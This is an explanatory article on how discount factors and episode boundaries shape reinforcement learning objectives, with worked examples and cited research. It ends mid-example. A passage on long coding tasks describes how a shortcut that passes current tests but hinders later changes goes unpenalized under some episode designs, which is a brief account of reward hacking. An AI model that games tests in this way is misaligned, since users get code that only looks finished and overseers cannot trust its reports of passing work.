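# Training AI systems to maximise discounted reward within an episode

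## What the objective is: reward, discount and episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and since 2022 it has played a large part in training language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

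Most of this training aims to maximise a sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less and rewards after the end of the episode don't count at all. How far ahead rewards count therefore depends on the discount factor, a number that sets how quickly their weight falls, and on where the designer ends the episode. These two settings affect how well a system performs, and they matter for safety because together they determine which consequences of an action can earn reward during training.

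### States, actions, rewards and the policy

At each step the system receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. The environment is everything outside the system that produces the states and rewards. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick actions. Today it is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each available action.

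The designer chooses the rewards. For a robot learning to walk, the reward might be the distance covered during each time step. For a chess program, it is usually 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end of the game. A chess program that learned only from immediate rewards would learn nothing about opening moves, since they all earn 0. The return, a sum of the rewards that follow an action, gives early moves credit for later results.

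The simplest way to learn from returns is to run the policy through a whole episode, work out the return that followed each action, and change the network so that each action becomes more likely in proportion to its return. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of such methods for language models, give the general form. For each step, the update direction is

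$$\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t) \times (\text{return after } A_t)$$

averaged over many episodes. Here π is the policy, θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the term with ∇ is the direction in which to move those numbers so as to make action A more probable in state S. Practical versions first subtract the return that the policy usually gets from that state. If the usual return is 6, an action followed by 8.1 gets a push of +2.1 and becomes likelier, while one followed by 4 gets a push of −2. All of this is about which actions training makes more probable; what the trained model comes to want, if it wants anything, is a separate question.

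### The return

For an episode with a fixed last step, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

with the last term being the reward at time T.

G_t is the return from time t, and T is the time at which the episode ends, so T − t steps remain. R_{t+k} is the reward that arrives k steps after time t, where k runs from 1 (the reward for the action about to be taken) to T − t, the last step. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. Because its exponent is k − 1, the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Environments and policies both involve chance, so training aims to maximise the expected return, the average over everything that might happen.

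In an episode of three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 10, and with γ = 0.9, the return at the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. One step later it is 9, and just before the last action it is 10. Each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later, and most learning algorithms use this relation.

Now suppose the designer ends the episode after two steps. Both rewards are 0, so the return is 0. The event that would have earned the 10 may still happen afterwards, but training does not count it, and the actions that led to it get no credit. Raising γ does not help, because the return is 0 even with γ = 1. In the three-step episode, a γ as low as 0.5 still gives a return of 2.5.

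### Fading and cutting off

Discounting gives later rewards less weight, but a large enough later reward can still outweigh a smaller immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives 49 steps after the next one has a weight of about 0.006, so 1,000 points at that distance are worth 5.7 now, and a system maximising its return would give up 5 immediate points to get them. It would give up nothing for a reward after the end of the episode, however large, because that reward doesn't count towards the return.

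The two limits also produce different behaviour. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that when a task lasts a fixed number of steps, the best action generally depends on how many steps remain. Their example is basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the right choice only in the final seconds. With a constant discount and no fixed end, the best action in a given state is the same on step 5 as on step 5,000.

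The effective horizon and the half-life make a discount factor easier to picture. The effective horizon is the sum of the infinite series of weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which equals 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the whole future carries as much weight as 100 undiscounted steps. The half-life is the delay at which the weight has dropped to one half. Solving γ^h = ½ gives h = ln 2/(−ln γ), which for γ close to 1 is about ln 2/(1−γ), or 0.69 times the effective horizon.

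| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps after the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none: only the next reward counts | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |
| 1 | unlimited | none: the weight never falls | 1 |

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb. When γ is near 1, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. With γ = 0.99, covering all but 5 per cent takes about 300 steps, and all but 1 per cent about 460.

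The discount and the episode boundary both limit how much future rewards count, and which one matters depends on γ and the number of steps left. In a 50-step episode with γ = 0.999, the last reward still has a weight of 0.95 at the start, so the boundary does nearly all the limiting. In a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.9, the boundary hardly affects a system at the start, but it always affects one near the end. With ten steps to go and γ = 0.99, the remaining rewards carry less than a tenth of the weight that an unending future would have. Pardo and colleagues note that γ = 1 is permissible when the episode has a fixed length, because the sum of rewards stays finite, though practitioners often keep γ below 1 to give priority to earlier rewards.

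### Value estimates and bootstrapping

Many algorithms train a second predictor alongside the policy. Its output, the value estimate, is a forecast of the return from a given state. The learner can improve the forecast by waiting for the episode to end and comparing it with the return that actually followed, which researchers call the Monte Carlo method. Or it can wait for a single step, and use the reward just received plus γ times its own forecast for the next state. This is bootstrapping. (Statisticians use the word for something else, a way of resampling data, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns.)

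In the three-step example, the true value after the first step is 9. If the learner forecasts that value correctly, the target for the starting state is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which the learner can compute two steps before the 10 arrives. If the forecast is 12 instead, the target becomes 10.8, and the error carries over into the estimate for the starting state. Bootstrapping therefore gives quicker and steadier feedback but can spread errors. Monte Carlo returns are right on average but vary widely between episodes. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models uses the Monte Carlo method.

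At the last step of an episode, the usual training target is the final reward alone, without a bootstrapped forecast of later reward. This makes sense if the task is over (termination), but is questionable if a time limit interrupted it (truncation).

### Where discounting comes from

The formula is older than machine learning. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces it to an article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Samuelson represented a person's preferences over time as a sum of the satisfaction felt in each period, up to a final period T. He multiplied the satisfaction k periods away by (1/(1+ρ))^k, where ρ is the person's discount rate. If γ stands for 1/(1+ρ), the sum has the same form as the return, including the final period. A discount rate of 1 per cent per step corresponds to a γ of about 0.99. Samuelson thought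 it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest, and Tjalling Koopmans strengthened the case for it in 1960 by deriving it from a set of axioms.

Mathematicians working on sequences of decisions needed discounting for a different reason. If a task never ends, the sum of rewards may be infinite, and infinite sums cannot rank policies. For example, a policy that earns 1 point per step forever and one that earns 2 both total infinity, but with γ = 0.99 their totals are 100 and 200. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Richard Bellman studied the discounted sum in 1957 and David Blackwell used it in 1962 to deal with this problem. Ronald Howard had examined an alternative in 1960, the average reward per step, which needs no discount. But it doesn't count rewards earned before a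 policy settles into a routine, and its mathematics is more awkward.

The discounted sum is easier to handle partly because the standard update of the value estimates is a contraction, a property *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for tasks without an end. When the update is applied to two different sets of estimates, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 10 falls to at most 9, then to at most 8.1. Repeated updating therefore settles on a single answer from any starting guess. When γ is close to 1, the guaranteed shrinkage per update is small.

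A discount factor can also represent a constant chance that the task ends after each step. The idea of play that might end at any moment is old in game theory. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* recounts that Shapley introduced games played in a sequence of random states, on the condition that play ends with probability 1. Suppose the task has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after every step, whatever the system does. The reward of 10 on the third step then arrives only if the task continues after both of the first two steps, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its expected value is therefore 8.1, the same figure that discounting at 0.9 gave. Dewanto and Gallagher state the general result that an undiscounted sum with a stopping chance of 1 − γ at each step has the same expectation as an endless sum discounted by γ. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement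 Learning* (2021) relies on the same interpretation when it adds a discount to make its calculation converge. The equivalence holds only if the chance of stopping is the same everywhere. If a robot is more likely to break down on stairs than on a flat floor, a designer who uses a constant γ will misstate the risk in both places.

Another advantage of constant discounting is that it keeps preferences consistent over time. Frederick and colleagues describe people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would also rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. If those preferences persist, such a person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the 30 days are up. This can't happen with a constant daily γ, because waiting one more day for the extra $10 is worthwhile whenever 110 × γ is more than 100, that is, when γ is above 0.909, however far away the money is.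 Human discount rates were not constant in a study that Richard Thaler published in 1981. People asked what sum would be as good as $15 now gave median answers of $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Consistency also requires γ to stay fixed as time passes. If it changes partway, a person may abandon earlier plans even though the rate is constant within each period.

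Practitioners probably use discounting mainly to reduce noise. A reward that comes 500 steps after an action also depends on the 499 actions in between and on much luck, so it is weak evidence of whether that action was wise. Including it at full weight makes the estimated return vary more from one episode to the next. Dewanto and Gallagher cite proofs that the variance of the policy updates rises with 1/(1−γ) while their bias, the systematic error from neglecting the far future, falls. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) also lists lower variance as a purpose of the discount factor, along with time preference and unknown ending times.

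Sometimes the discount is part of the problem itself, as when money loses value or a machine may fail. Much more often, as Dewanto and Gallagher stress, it is artificial, and the designer adds it so that the learning will work. An artificial discount still changes which policy scores best. A designer who lowers γ only to make training less noisy also makes distant rewards count for less, whether or not anyone thinks they should in that task.

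### Steps and episodes as design choices

Using the formula requires first deciding what a step is and where an episode begins and ends. Rawat gives the example of film recommendation, where engineers often treat each suggestion as a complete one-step problem, with the click or rating as its reward and no effect on the next visitor. But viewers are exploring the catalogue and changing their tastes as they go. Rawat calls treating them as a stream of unrelated visits "a modeling choice, not a fact about the world."

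The step and the episode are easiest to define in a board game such as chess. A step is one move by the program, the opponent's reply is part of the environment, and an episode is one game. A designer could instead make the episode a match of ten games, and the program might then earn more reward by losing an early game in a way that exposed the opponent's habits. Training on single-game episodes gives no credit for that. The discount also makes training favour quick wins, although the rules of chess treat all wins alike. If a win earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a win on the program's 20th move is worth 0.83 at the start of the game, and a win on its 40th is worth 0.68.

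Walking has no natural end. A fall may end the episode, and otherwise the designer imposes a time limit to reset the robot and give it varied experience. The length of a time step is an engineering choice. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments with a simulated one-legged hopper, a million time steps last about two hours, or about 0.007 seconds each. The usual episode of 1,000 steps lasts about seven seconds, and a γ of 0.99, one of the settings they tested, gives an effective horizon of less than one second. With the same γ, a controller that acted a tenth as often would have an effective horizon ten times as long in seconds.

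In the usual setup for a chatbot, as Yang and colleagues describe it, each step produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The state is the user's prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each step adds one token to it. An episode is one whole reply. It ends when the model produces a special end marker or reaches a maximum length, so the policy largely determines how long its episodes last. The reward normally comes once, at the end, for instance from a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

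A designer can also treat a whole turn as one step, where a turn is a complete reply or a complete call to an outside tool such as a search engine. This choice changes the effect of the discount factor. Suppose a reply of 500 tokens earns a reward of 1 when it is finished, and γ is 0.99. The return at the start of the reply is less than 0.007 if each token is a step, but 1 if the whole reply is a step. The designer chooses the length of the episode separately. It can be one reply, in which case the user's reaction in the next message adds nothing to the return, or the entire conversation.

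All of these choices come up in a long coding task. A model might spend 200 turns reading files, editing them and running commands, at perhaps 300 tokens a turn, before automatic tests check the program and supply the reward. With γ = 0.99 per turn, the test reward has a weight of about 0.14 at the first turn. With γ = 0.99 per token, its weight 60,000 tokens earlier is effectively zero, so early decisions about how to structure the program receive no usable signal. The designer could end the episode after each command and reward commands that run without an error, end it when the tests pass, or keep it open through the next three changes that users ask for. A shortcut that passes the current tests but makes a later feature hard to add does not lower the return under the first two arrangements. Under the third it can, if the later changes fall inside the episode and γ leaves them enough weight.

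## Choosing the discount factor

Suppose an agent, the usual name for a system that learns in this way, can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 that arrives n steps later, but not both. At the moment of choice the later reward is worth 10γⁿ, so waiting brings the higher return as long as 10γⁿ is more than 1. Solving for n gives

$$n < \frac{\ln 10}{-\ln \gamma}$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises its return will wait up to 21 steps for a reward ten times as large as one it could take immediately. With γ = 0.99 it will wait up to 229 steps, and with γ = 0.999 up to 2,301. With γ = 0 it never waits, which is why some researchers propose that setting as a safety measure.

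The longest worthwhile wait grows only with the logarithm of the later reward. With γ = 0.9, raising that reward from 10 to 100 extends the wait from 21 steps to 43, and a wait of 1,000 steps would require a reward of about 10⁴⁶. A designer whose task has long delays therefore has to raise γ or give some of the reward earlier.

The agent's behaviour switches abruptly as the discount factor γ changes. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 100 steps. The two options are equally good at γ = 0.977, so raising γ from 0.97 to 0.98 reverses the agent's choice, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.999 has no effect. A real task contains many such choices, each with its own threshold. Two training runs with slightly different discount factors can therefore produce quite different policies, while a much larger difference elsewhere in the range can have no effect. Close to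 a threshold, the two options have almost the same return, and random variation in the training data may determine which one the agent learns to choose.

### Blackwell optimality

Raising γ can also reverse a choice and then reverse it back. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example in which one action earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another earns 0, then 6, then −8. The second action has a return of 6γ − 8γ². At γ = 0.1 this is 0.52, so the agent chooses the first action. At γ = 0.4 it is 1.12, because the 6 adds 2.4 and the −8 subtracts only 1.28, so the agent chooses the second. At γ = 0.9 it is −1.08, and the agent chooses the first again. An agent with an intermediate discount factor can therefore do worse over the whole task than one that considers only the next reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik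 prove that a task can have any number of such reversals, at any chosen values of γ.

If a task has finitely many states and actions, the reversals eventually stop. The return of a fixed policy is then a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such curves either coincide or cross a finite number of times. Finitely many policies always take the same action in the same state, so among these there is a last crossing somewhere below 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how this divides the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. A policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that one always exists in such tasks. In the example, taking the 1 at once is Blackwell optimal.

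A designer could therefore set γ above the last threshold, but that threshold depends on the details of the task and can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites constructions in which the effective horizon needed grows roughly as 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is about a million steps. These are worst cases, and many tasks have much lower thresholds, but a designer who doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves can't calculate the threshold. A higher γ can also require much more computation. According to the same paper, the computation needed by some methods that start without a model of the task grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so going from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 could multiply it by 1,000.

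### Discounted return and total return

Engineers usually train on the discounted return and then judge the result by the total reward, such as the points scored in a game or the distance a robot walked. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) plotted episodes from standard control tasks and found that, at γ = 0.97, episodes with the same discounted return could have widely different totals. A designer can make the same plot for their own task. If episodes with the same discounted return have widely different totals there too, the discounted return is not separating good episodes from mediocre ones.

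The disagreement can be severe when an agent can return to states it has already visited. A version of the paper's example has two states, A and B. Moving from A to B gives a reward of −1. From B, the agent can finish the task for another −1 or return to A for +0.99. Each round trip has a total undiscounted reward of −0.01, so an agent that keeps looping eventually loses more reward than it would by finishing.

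| Measure, starting from A | Finish at once | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | −1.99 | −1.00 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.999 | −2.00 | −5.50 |
| Total reward | −2 | −10 after 1,000 round trips, and still falling |

With γ = 0.99, the agent loops forever because looping delays the negative reward for finishing, and discounting reduces a distant enough negative reward to almost zero.

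Yin and colleagues conclude that looping may still win however close γ gets to 1. Their example supports this only because they set the reward for going back equal to γ, so it rises with γ. If the reward is fixed at 0.99, looping wins only when γ is below about 0.9967, and if it is fixed at 0.999, only when γ is below about 0.9997. Any fixed task of this kind therefore has a high enough γ, but no single γ is high enough for every task. Yin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the total reward lost by training on the discounted return. Part of the limit is proportional to (1−γ) times the length of the longest possible episode, and better training doesn't reduce that part. If loops can be endless, the limit is infinite and guarantees nothing, but this doesn't prove that the loss is large.

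One remedy they propose is to change the value that the learner assigns to the end of the task, normally 0. In the example with γ = 0.99, an end value of 2.02 makes finishing from A worth −0.01, which beats the −1 for looping. The change adds the same amount to the total reward of every policy that finishes, so their ranking by total reward stays the same. However, an end value that is too high can make failing better than continuing. In CartPole, a standard test, a cart balances a pole and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. At γ = 0.99, balancing forever is worth 100, so an end value above 100 makes dropping the pole the better choice. When Yin and colleagues set it to 100.1, one algorithm learned to end its episodes within ten steps, whereas with an end value of 0 it reached the limit of 500.

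The other remedy changes the rewards. It ranks stored episodes by total reward, then reassigns their discounted returns in the same order, so that the episode with the highest total gets the highest return. It also enforces a minimum gap between good episodes whose discounted returns are nearly equal. Finally, it adds the same small amount to every reward in an episode so that the rewards add up to the new discounted return. In simulated landing and walking tasks, this improved results at γ = 0.97. In walking tasks of up to 8,000 steps, it beat ordinary training at γ = 0.999, where the returns were so large that the networks had trouble predicting them. But the altered rewards lose their original meaning and may change sign, so an engineer can't tell from them what the designer valued. The method also has a setting that needs tuning for each task.

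### The case for a lower discount factor

Even a designer who cares only about total reward may get better results by training with a low γ. Long returns are noisy, and a low γ reduces that noise. It can also reduce overfitting, in which a learner treats chance patterns in its data as if they held generally.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that estimates from data where each action leads, then computes the best policy for this estimated model. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, so if the rewards are known, errors in these estimates do no harm. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the estimates. For a task with ten states and two actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, an error in the model can more easily lead the agent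 to choose a bad policy.

They also prove a limit on the loss. If γ_eval is the discount factor by which the designer judges the policy, γ the one used for planning, and R_max the largest possible reward, then with probability 1 − δ

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

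Here n is the number of observations for each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term accounts for the loss from looking less far ahead than the designer does. With γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, it falls from 90 at γ = 0.9 to 0 at γ = 0.99. The second term accounts for the loss from an inaccurate model, and the fraction in front of its square root rises from 200 to 20,000 over the same range. Quadrupling the data halves the second term, so the best γ should rise as data accumulates.

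Their experiments showed this effect. They generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, gave the planner between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience, and evaluated the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. On average, the best planning γ was below 0.7, and it increased with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in a larger problem where the planner samples possible futures instead of using recorded data. A moderate planning depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth grew with the number of samples. To choose γ in practice, they tested cross-validation, planning on part of the data and scoring the policy on the rest. It came close to the best fixed γ at every dataset size, though they warn that small validation sets can favour short-sighted policies.

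More recent systems show a similar effect when they plan with a neural network that predicts outcomes. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that the best planning depth on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At a depth of 20, return fell by between 9 and 86 per cent on three of the four tasks, and planning took three to five times as long. Prediction errors build up with each step, so beyond some depth the planner is mostly responding to those errors.

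A lower γ can help even when the system does no planning. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several methods that learn by bootstrapping, lowering γ is equivalent to leaving it unchanged and adding a penalty to the learner's error measure. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. How much a lower γ helps depends on the size of the dataset, which situations it covers and how quickly the task moves between states.

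The choice of discount factor also depends on the structure of the task. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) define action variation as the most that the choice of action can change the probabilities of what comes next. If it is zero, actions affect only the immediate reward, and γ = 0 loses nothing. The one-step treatment of film recommendations is sound under this condition. Lefebvre and Durand extend the analysis to agents that see only part of the state. Such an agent can't tell some situations apart, so its choice of action makes a smaller predictable difference to what it will see next, and a short horizon may reduce its performance less. They acknowledge that part of this argument rests on loose bounds, so it is a reason to try lower values of γ but doesn't provide a way to calculate the right one.

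### The missing factor in the usual update

Setting γ in the training code doesn't guarantee that training maximises the discounted return. For the return from the start of an episode, with steps counted from 0, the correct update direction is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\, Q_\gamma(S_t, A_t)\right]$$

where Q_γ is the expected discounted return after taking action A in state S. The factor γᵗ belongs there because, seen from the start, an improvement at step t is worth only γᵗ as much as the same improvement at step 0. Common code leaves it out, as does the simple update described in the previous section. There is a practical reason for this. With γ = 0.99, the 500th step would count for less than 1 per cent of the first, and a walking robot would learn almost nothing about the later part of its walk.

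Without the γᵗ factor, training judges each action by a discounted return but gives every step in the episode equal importance. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that on some tasks the resulting update is not the gradient of any function, so there is no objective that it maximises by gradient ascent. In one of the paper's examples, an episode has three rewards, γ is 0, and the policy has a single adjustable number, so it must favour the same action in every state. Always choosing the first action earns 1, −2 and 100, and always choosing the second earns −1, 2 and −100. The first action is better by 2 at the first step. At the second step the second action looks better by 4, because with γ = 0 the later reward of 100 or −100, which depends on this choice, doesn't count. The second difference outweighs the first, so training moves the policy towards the second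 action until it nearly always takes it. That policy has the lowest possible total reward, −99, and the lowest possible discounted return from the start, −1. With the γᵗ factor, only the first step would count, and the policy would learn to take the first action.

A policy with one adjustable number is artificial, but any neural network uses the same numbers in many states, and Nota and Thomas say similar examples exist with γ at 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. They also reviewed the papers behind eight popular algorithms. All eight algorithms leave the factor out, and only one of the papers mentions this. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as an approximation to the one that would maximise total reward, and proves that its systematic error is at most proportional to 1 − γ, so the error disappears at γ = 1. This may partly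 explain why leaving the factor out works well in practice, but Nota and Thomas consider the full explanation an open question. An engineer who reads γ = 0.99 in a configuration file knows how far ahead each action gets credit, but shouldn't infer that the finished policy maximises the discounted return.

### Long games: OpenAI Five and Agent57

Some tasks need a long horizon despite its drawbacks. The best-known case is OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. OpenAI reported in 2018 that it had raised γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. The system acted 7.5 times a second, so these half-lives are 346 and 2,310 steps. At the lower setting, a reward ten minutes away has a weight of about 0.0001, so an early decision gets practically no credit for its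 effect on the late game. At the higher setting the weight is 0.26. Raising γ during training is also consistent with the finding that the best γ rises with the amount of data. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions.

Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, adjusted the discount factor automatically. It trained a family of policies that differed in γ and in how much they explored, and a separate learning rule selected among them during training. It was the first system to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set. One of the hardest had been Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, so an agent that discounts heavily has little reason to steer through the gates.

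Since then, researchers have tried several ways to get the benefits of a long horizon without relying on γ alone. One is the reward adjustment of Yin and colleagues, and another is to combine a short lookahead with a value estimate for everything beyond it. According to *HaM-World*, the standard version of TD-MPC2, a system that plans with a learned model, looks only three steps ahead, and DreamerV3, which trains on experience simulated by its own learned model, simulates 15 steps at a time. The value estimate has its own discount factor, which the designer must still choose. Lefebvre and Durand observe that researchers working in simulation tend to copy the high discount factors of the Atari literature, while practical applications with little data often use γ = 0.

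### Tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no episodes. Discounting is common in these tasks too, but Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that this is a mistake.

The argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, which is one whose discounted return from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Some policy always meets this standard when the agent can store a separate action for each state. Large tasks have too many states for that, so the agent uses function approximation, meaning a compact formula, such as a neural network, that can't represent every policy. Improving the network's choices in one state may then worsen them in another. If policy X is better from state A and policy Y is better from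 state B, the definition doesn't rank them. Usually no policy that the network can represent is best from every state, so "the best available policy" has no meaning under this definition.

The discount factor γ does not affect how policies rank if each policy is scored by its average discounted return over states, with states weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run. Under this weighting, the expected reward is the same at every future step, so the score equals the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. A policy that earns 0.4 per step scores 4 with γ = 0.9 and 40 with γ = 0.99, but every other policy's score also grows tenfold, so the ranking stays the same. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the average reward directly, and point to algorithms that do so, the first of them from 1993.

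Ordinary discounted algorithms don't necessarily maximise average reward per step. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes lead back to the choice after five steps, the larger reward averages 0.4 per step and the smaller 0.2, but an agent with γ below 0.841 always takes the smaller.

A designer can answer the claim that no optimisation problem exists by scoring each policy by its expected discounted return from the starting states, so that any two policies can be compared by a single number. Nota and Thomas give the exact update for this score in episodic tasks, and under standard conditions it converges to a point where no small change to the policy would improve the score. Naik and colleagues reject the score because it gives too much weight to the beginning of a task that goes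 on forever. They are objecting to the choice of objective, and so accept that one exists. Their objection also has less force when engineers train in a simulator that they keep resetting, since the starting states then recur.

Average reward ignores one-off gains and losses. It can also jump when the policy changes slightly, which, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note, causes problems for methods that improve a policy in small steps. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a good state and its policy never leaves that state. Its average reward is 1. If the policy changes so that each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into a state where the agent earns nothing ever again, its average reward drops to 0, because it will eventually fall into that state. Its discounted return with γ = 0.99 drops only from 100 to 99. The discounted return changes smoothly with the policy, which helps the agent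 learn, but certain eventual failure lowers it by only 1 per cent.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that in any task with finitely many states and actions, there is a γ above which every policy that is best for the discounted return is also best for the average reward. Discounted methods could then find a policy with the best average reward without the special assumptions that many average-reward algorithms need. But the proof covers the set of all possible policies, so it doesn't show which policy is best among those a given network can represent. Naik and colleagues add that the required γ is unknown in advance and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Their criticism is therefore strongest for systems that run for a very long time without a reset, including those with episodes so long that Naik and colleagues call them "episodic in name only".

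## Deciding how an episode ends

Designers limit the length of an episode for two reasons. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a ten-lap race, where nothing the car does after the finish line matters. Sometimes it is only a convenience for training, as when a robot is learning to walk but should eventually be able to walk for as long as its owner wants. The training code has to distinguish between these cases because they require different training targets at the last step.

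*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a car race to show how the choice between termination and truncation changes behaviour. If the last lap ends in termination, a car loses no reward if it would crash just past the finish line. If the last lap ends in truncation, training favours driving as though the race continued, which is safer but slower over the laps that count. The Gymnasium library, an open-source collection of training environments, reports termination and truncation as separate signals. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, didn't clearly separate them.

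### The target for the last step

For a learner that bootstraps after every step, the target y for the value estimate is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s') & \text{at a truncation, and at every ordinary step} \end{cases}$$

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows and v̂(s′) is the learner's value estimate for it. At a termination no further reward is possible, so the future is worth 0. At a truncation the future is still worth something, and the value estimate stands in for the rewards that the learner will never observe.

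Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays on its feet, with γ = 0.99. Walking forever has a discounted return of 100. If a time limit interrupts a steady walk, the correct target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Code that treats the time limit as a termination gives a target of 1.

The error spreads beyond the final step because the same stride can occur on step 10 and on step 1,000. If the learner has no clock and can't tell one stride from another, it settles on an average of the conflicting targets. Its estimate is then about 91 instead of 100 with episodes of 1,000 steps, about 67 with 200 steps, and about 34 with 50 steps. Treating the time limit as a termination acts like lowering the discount factor, and shorter episodes lower it further. Rawat calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in this kind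 of training, ahead of many differences between named algorithms.

The opposite mistake is to bootstrap past a real ending. Suppose the robot falls, earns 0 for that step, and the network outputs 50 for the fallen posture. The target becomes 49.5 when it should be 0, so falling looks almost harmless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the most common one-line bug in computing returns. The program doesn't crash, and the only symptom is that the agent learns badly. The book's test for the bug is to check that the target equals the immediate reward, to within a millionth, at every step marked as a termination. This test can't catch a time limit wrongly marked as a termination, because the target then equals the reward as well. An engineer can look for that error by checking the lengths of the episodes marked as terminated. If many of them are exactly as long as the limit, the labels are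 probably wrong.

Even code with the right labels can use the wrong next state. Training programs usually store experience in blocks of fixed length, and one block may hold the end of one episode and the start of another. The state stored after a truncation is then the first state of the new episode, not the state the old episode would have continued from. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library for computing returns quickly, therefore requires the user to supply the value estimate for the true final state. The library treats a block that ends mid-episode as a third case, in which the learner bootstraps from the next state because the episode has not ended.

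### When the limit belongs to the task

An agent with a real deadline needs information about how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show this with an example they call the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. Suppose the episode lasts five steps and γ = 1. Jumping on the first step gives a return of −3, because the reward of 1 is followed by four rewards of −1. Jumping on the fourth step gives a return of 0, and jumping on the fifth gives 1, so the best policy is to stay in A for four steps and then jump.

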